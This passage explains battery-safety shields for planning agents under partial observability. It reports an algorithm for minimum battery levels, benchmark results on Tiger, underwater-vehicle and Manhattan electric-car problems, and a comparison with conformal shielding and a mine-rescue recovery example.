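A drone with a 10-unit battery can safely use 30 units in total if it recharges often enough, but it will crash if it tries to fly between two chargers that are 11 units apart. A limit on total consumption would therefore be the wrong constraint.

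Their shield stores a minimum battery level for each action and each set of states the agent might be in. Suppose an electric car needs 2 units to reach the next charger in light traffic and 4 in peak traffic. The shield requires 4 units until the car's observations rule out peak traffic, and 2 after that.

The car must be able to measure its battery level, but the sensor need not be perfect. If the sensor's maximum error is known, the shield can subtract it from the reading. The car must also be able to detect when it is at a charging station.

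An agent could survive forever by returning to a charger from which it can never safely reach its goal. When computing the minimum levels, the algorithm finds such chargers, stops counting them as chargers, and recalculates all the levels. It repeats this until nothing changes. The finished shield blocks an action only if it could empty the battery or leave the agent with no safe way to be sure of reaching the goal. Every policy that never empties the battery and is sure to reach the goal remains available.

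Ajdarów and colleagues compared POMCP with and without the shield, using 1,000 runs for Tiger and 100 for each of the other problems. In this version of Tiger, listening uses energy. The other problems include an underwater vehicle that drifts with the current and has a noisy position sensor, and an electric car that drives through Manhattan without knowing the traffic level.

| Problem | Never ran out, no shield | Never ran out, shield | Reached goal, no shield | Reached goal, shield |
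| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger, unreliable hearing | 86.8% | 100% | 48.5% | 57.3% |
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 grid | 61% | 100% | 60% | 98% |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 grid | 6% | 100% | 5% | 87% |
| Electric car in Manhattan | 99% | 100% | 56% | 50% |

On the underwater grids, the shield also helped the vehicle reach its goal, because the search no longer wasted simulations on routes that would drain the battery. The comparison probably exaggerates this benefit, because the unshielded planner was penalized no more for draining the battery than for failing to reach the goal for any other reason. A larger penalty might have made it avoid those routes more often.

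Computing the shield took 494 seconds for the largest underwater grid, which has 400 states, but only 65 seconds for Manhattan, which has 22,434. In Manhattan, the car's position is always known and only the traffic level, one of three, is uncertain, so the computation has far fewer sets of states to consider.

### Are these limits too cautious?

The Manhattan result is only weak evidence that they are, because the difference between 56 and 50 successes in 100 runs could easily be due to chance. Ajdarów and colleagues explain, plausibly, that the unshielded car takes a quick route with a small risk of running out, while the shielded car makes slower progress.

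Even if the loss is real, it may be worth accepting. If the risk of running out is 1% per trip, a car that makes two trips a day will run out about seven times a year. That may be tolerable for a car, which can be towed, but not for a drone over a city.

A stronger objection is that some problems have no safe policy. Fuel use, like the normally distributed movement errors in Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner, may have no upper limit unless the engineer sets one in the model. So someone still has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore, and the phrase "with probability one" makes that decision easy to miss.

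*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises existing POMDP shields for considering only safety with probability one over unlimited time, and aims instead for a chosen probability of safety over a limited number of steps. Choosing the probability makes the accepted risk explicit, and limiting the number of steps suits a robot with a short task, where giving up reward for safety in the distant future has little benefit.

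The loss from a strict limit also depends on what the agent can find out and do. A working gauge raised the van's average reward from 0 to 5 under the same limit. Guo and Wang (2026), in *Distinguish or Homogenize*, point out that an agent can sometimes change its situation so that it no longer needs the missing information. Their example is a mine rescue robot that has 14% of its battery left and can't tell a methane leak from smoke. It can use 6% to identify the gas, or 6% to open ventilation doors so that the same exit route works in both cases.

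For problems where the agent knows what each action costs under each outcome, they calculate the smallest battery level that guarantees a recovery. It is the cheaper of two options:

- carry out the cheapest plan that works for every fault still possible; or
- take the action with the lowest worst-case total, counting its own cost and the battery needed afterwards.

Suppose recovery takes another 5% for methane or 9% for smoke once the robot has identified the gas. Identifying the gas first could then use 15% in total, which is more than the robot has. If leaving through the ventilated shaft takes 7%, opening the doors first uses 13% whichever gas it is, so the robot can guarantee its escape without identifying the gas.
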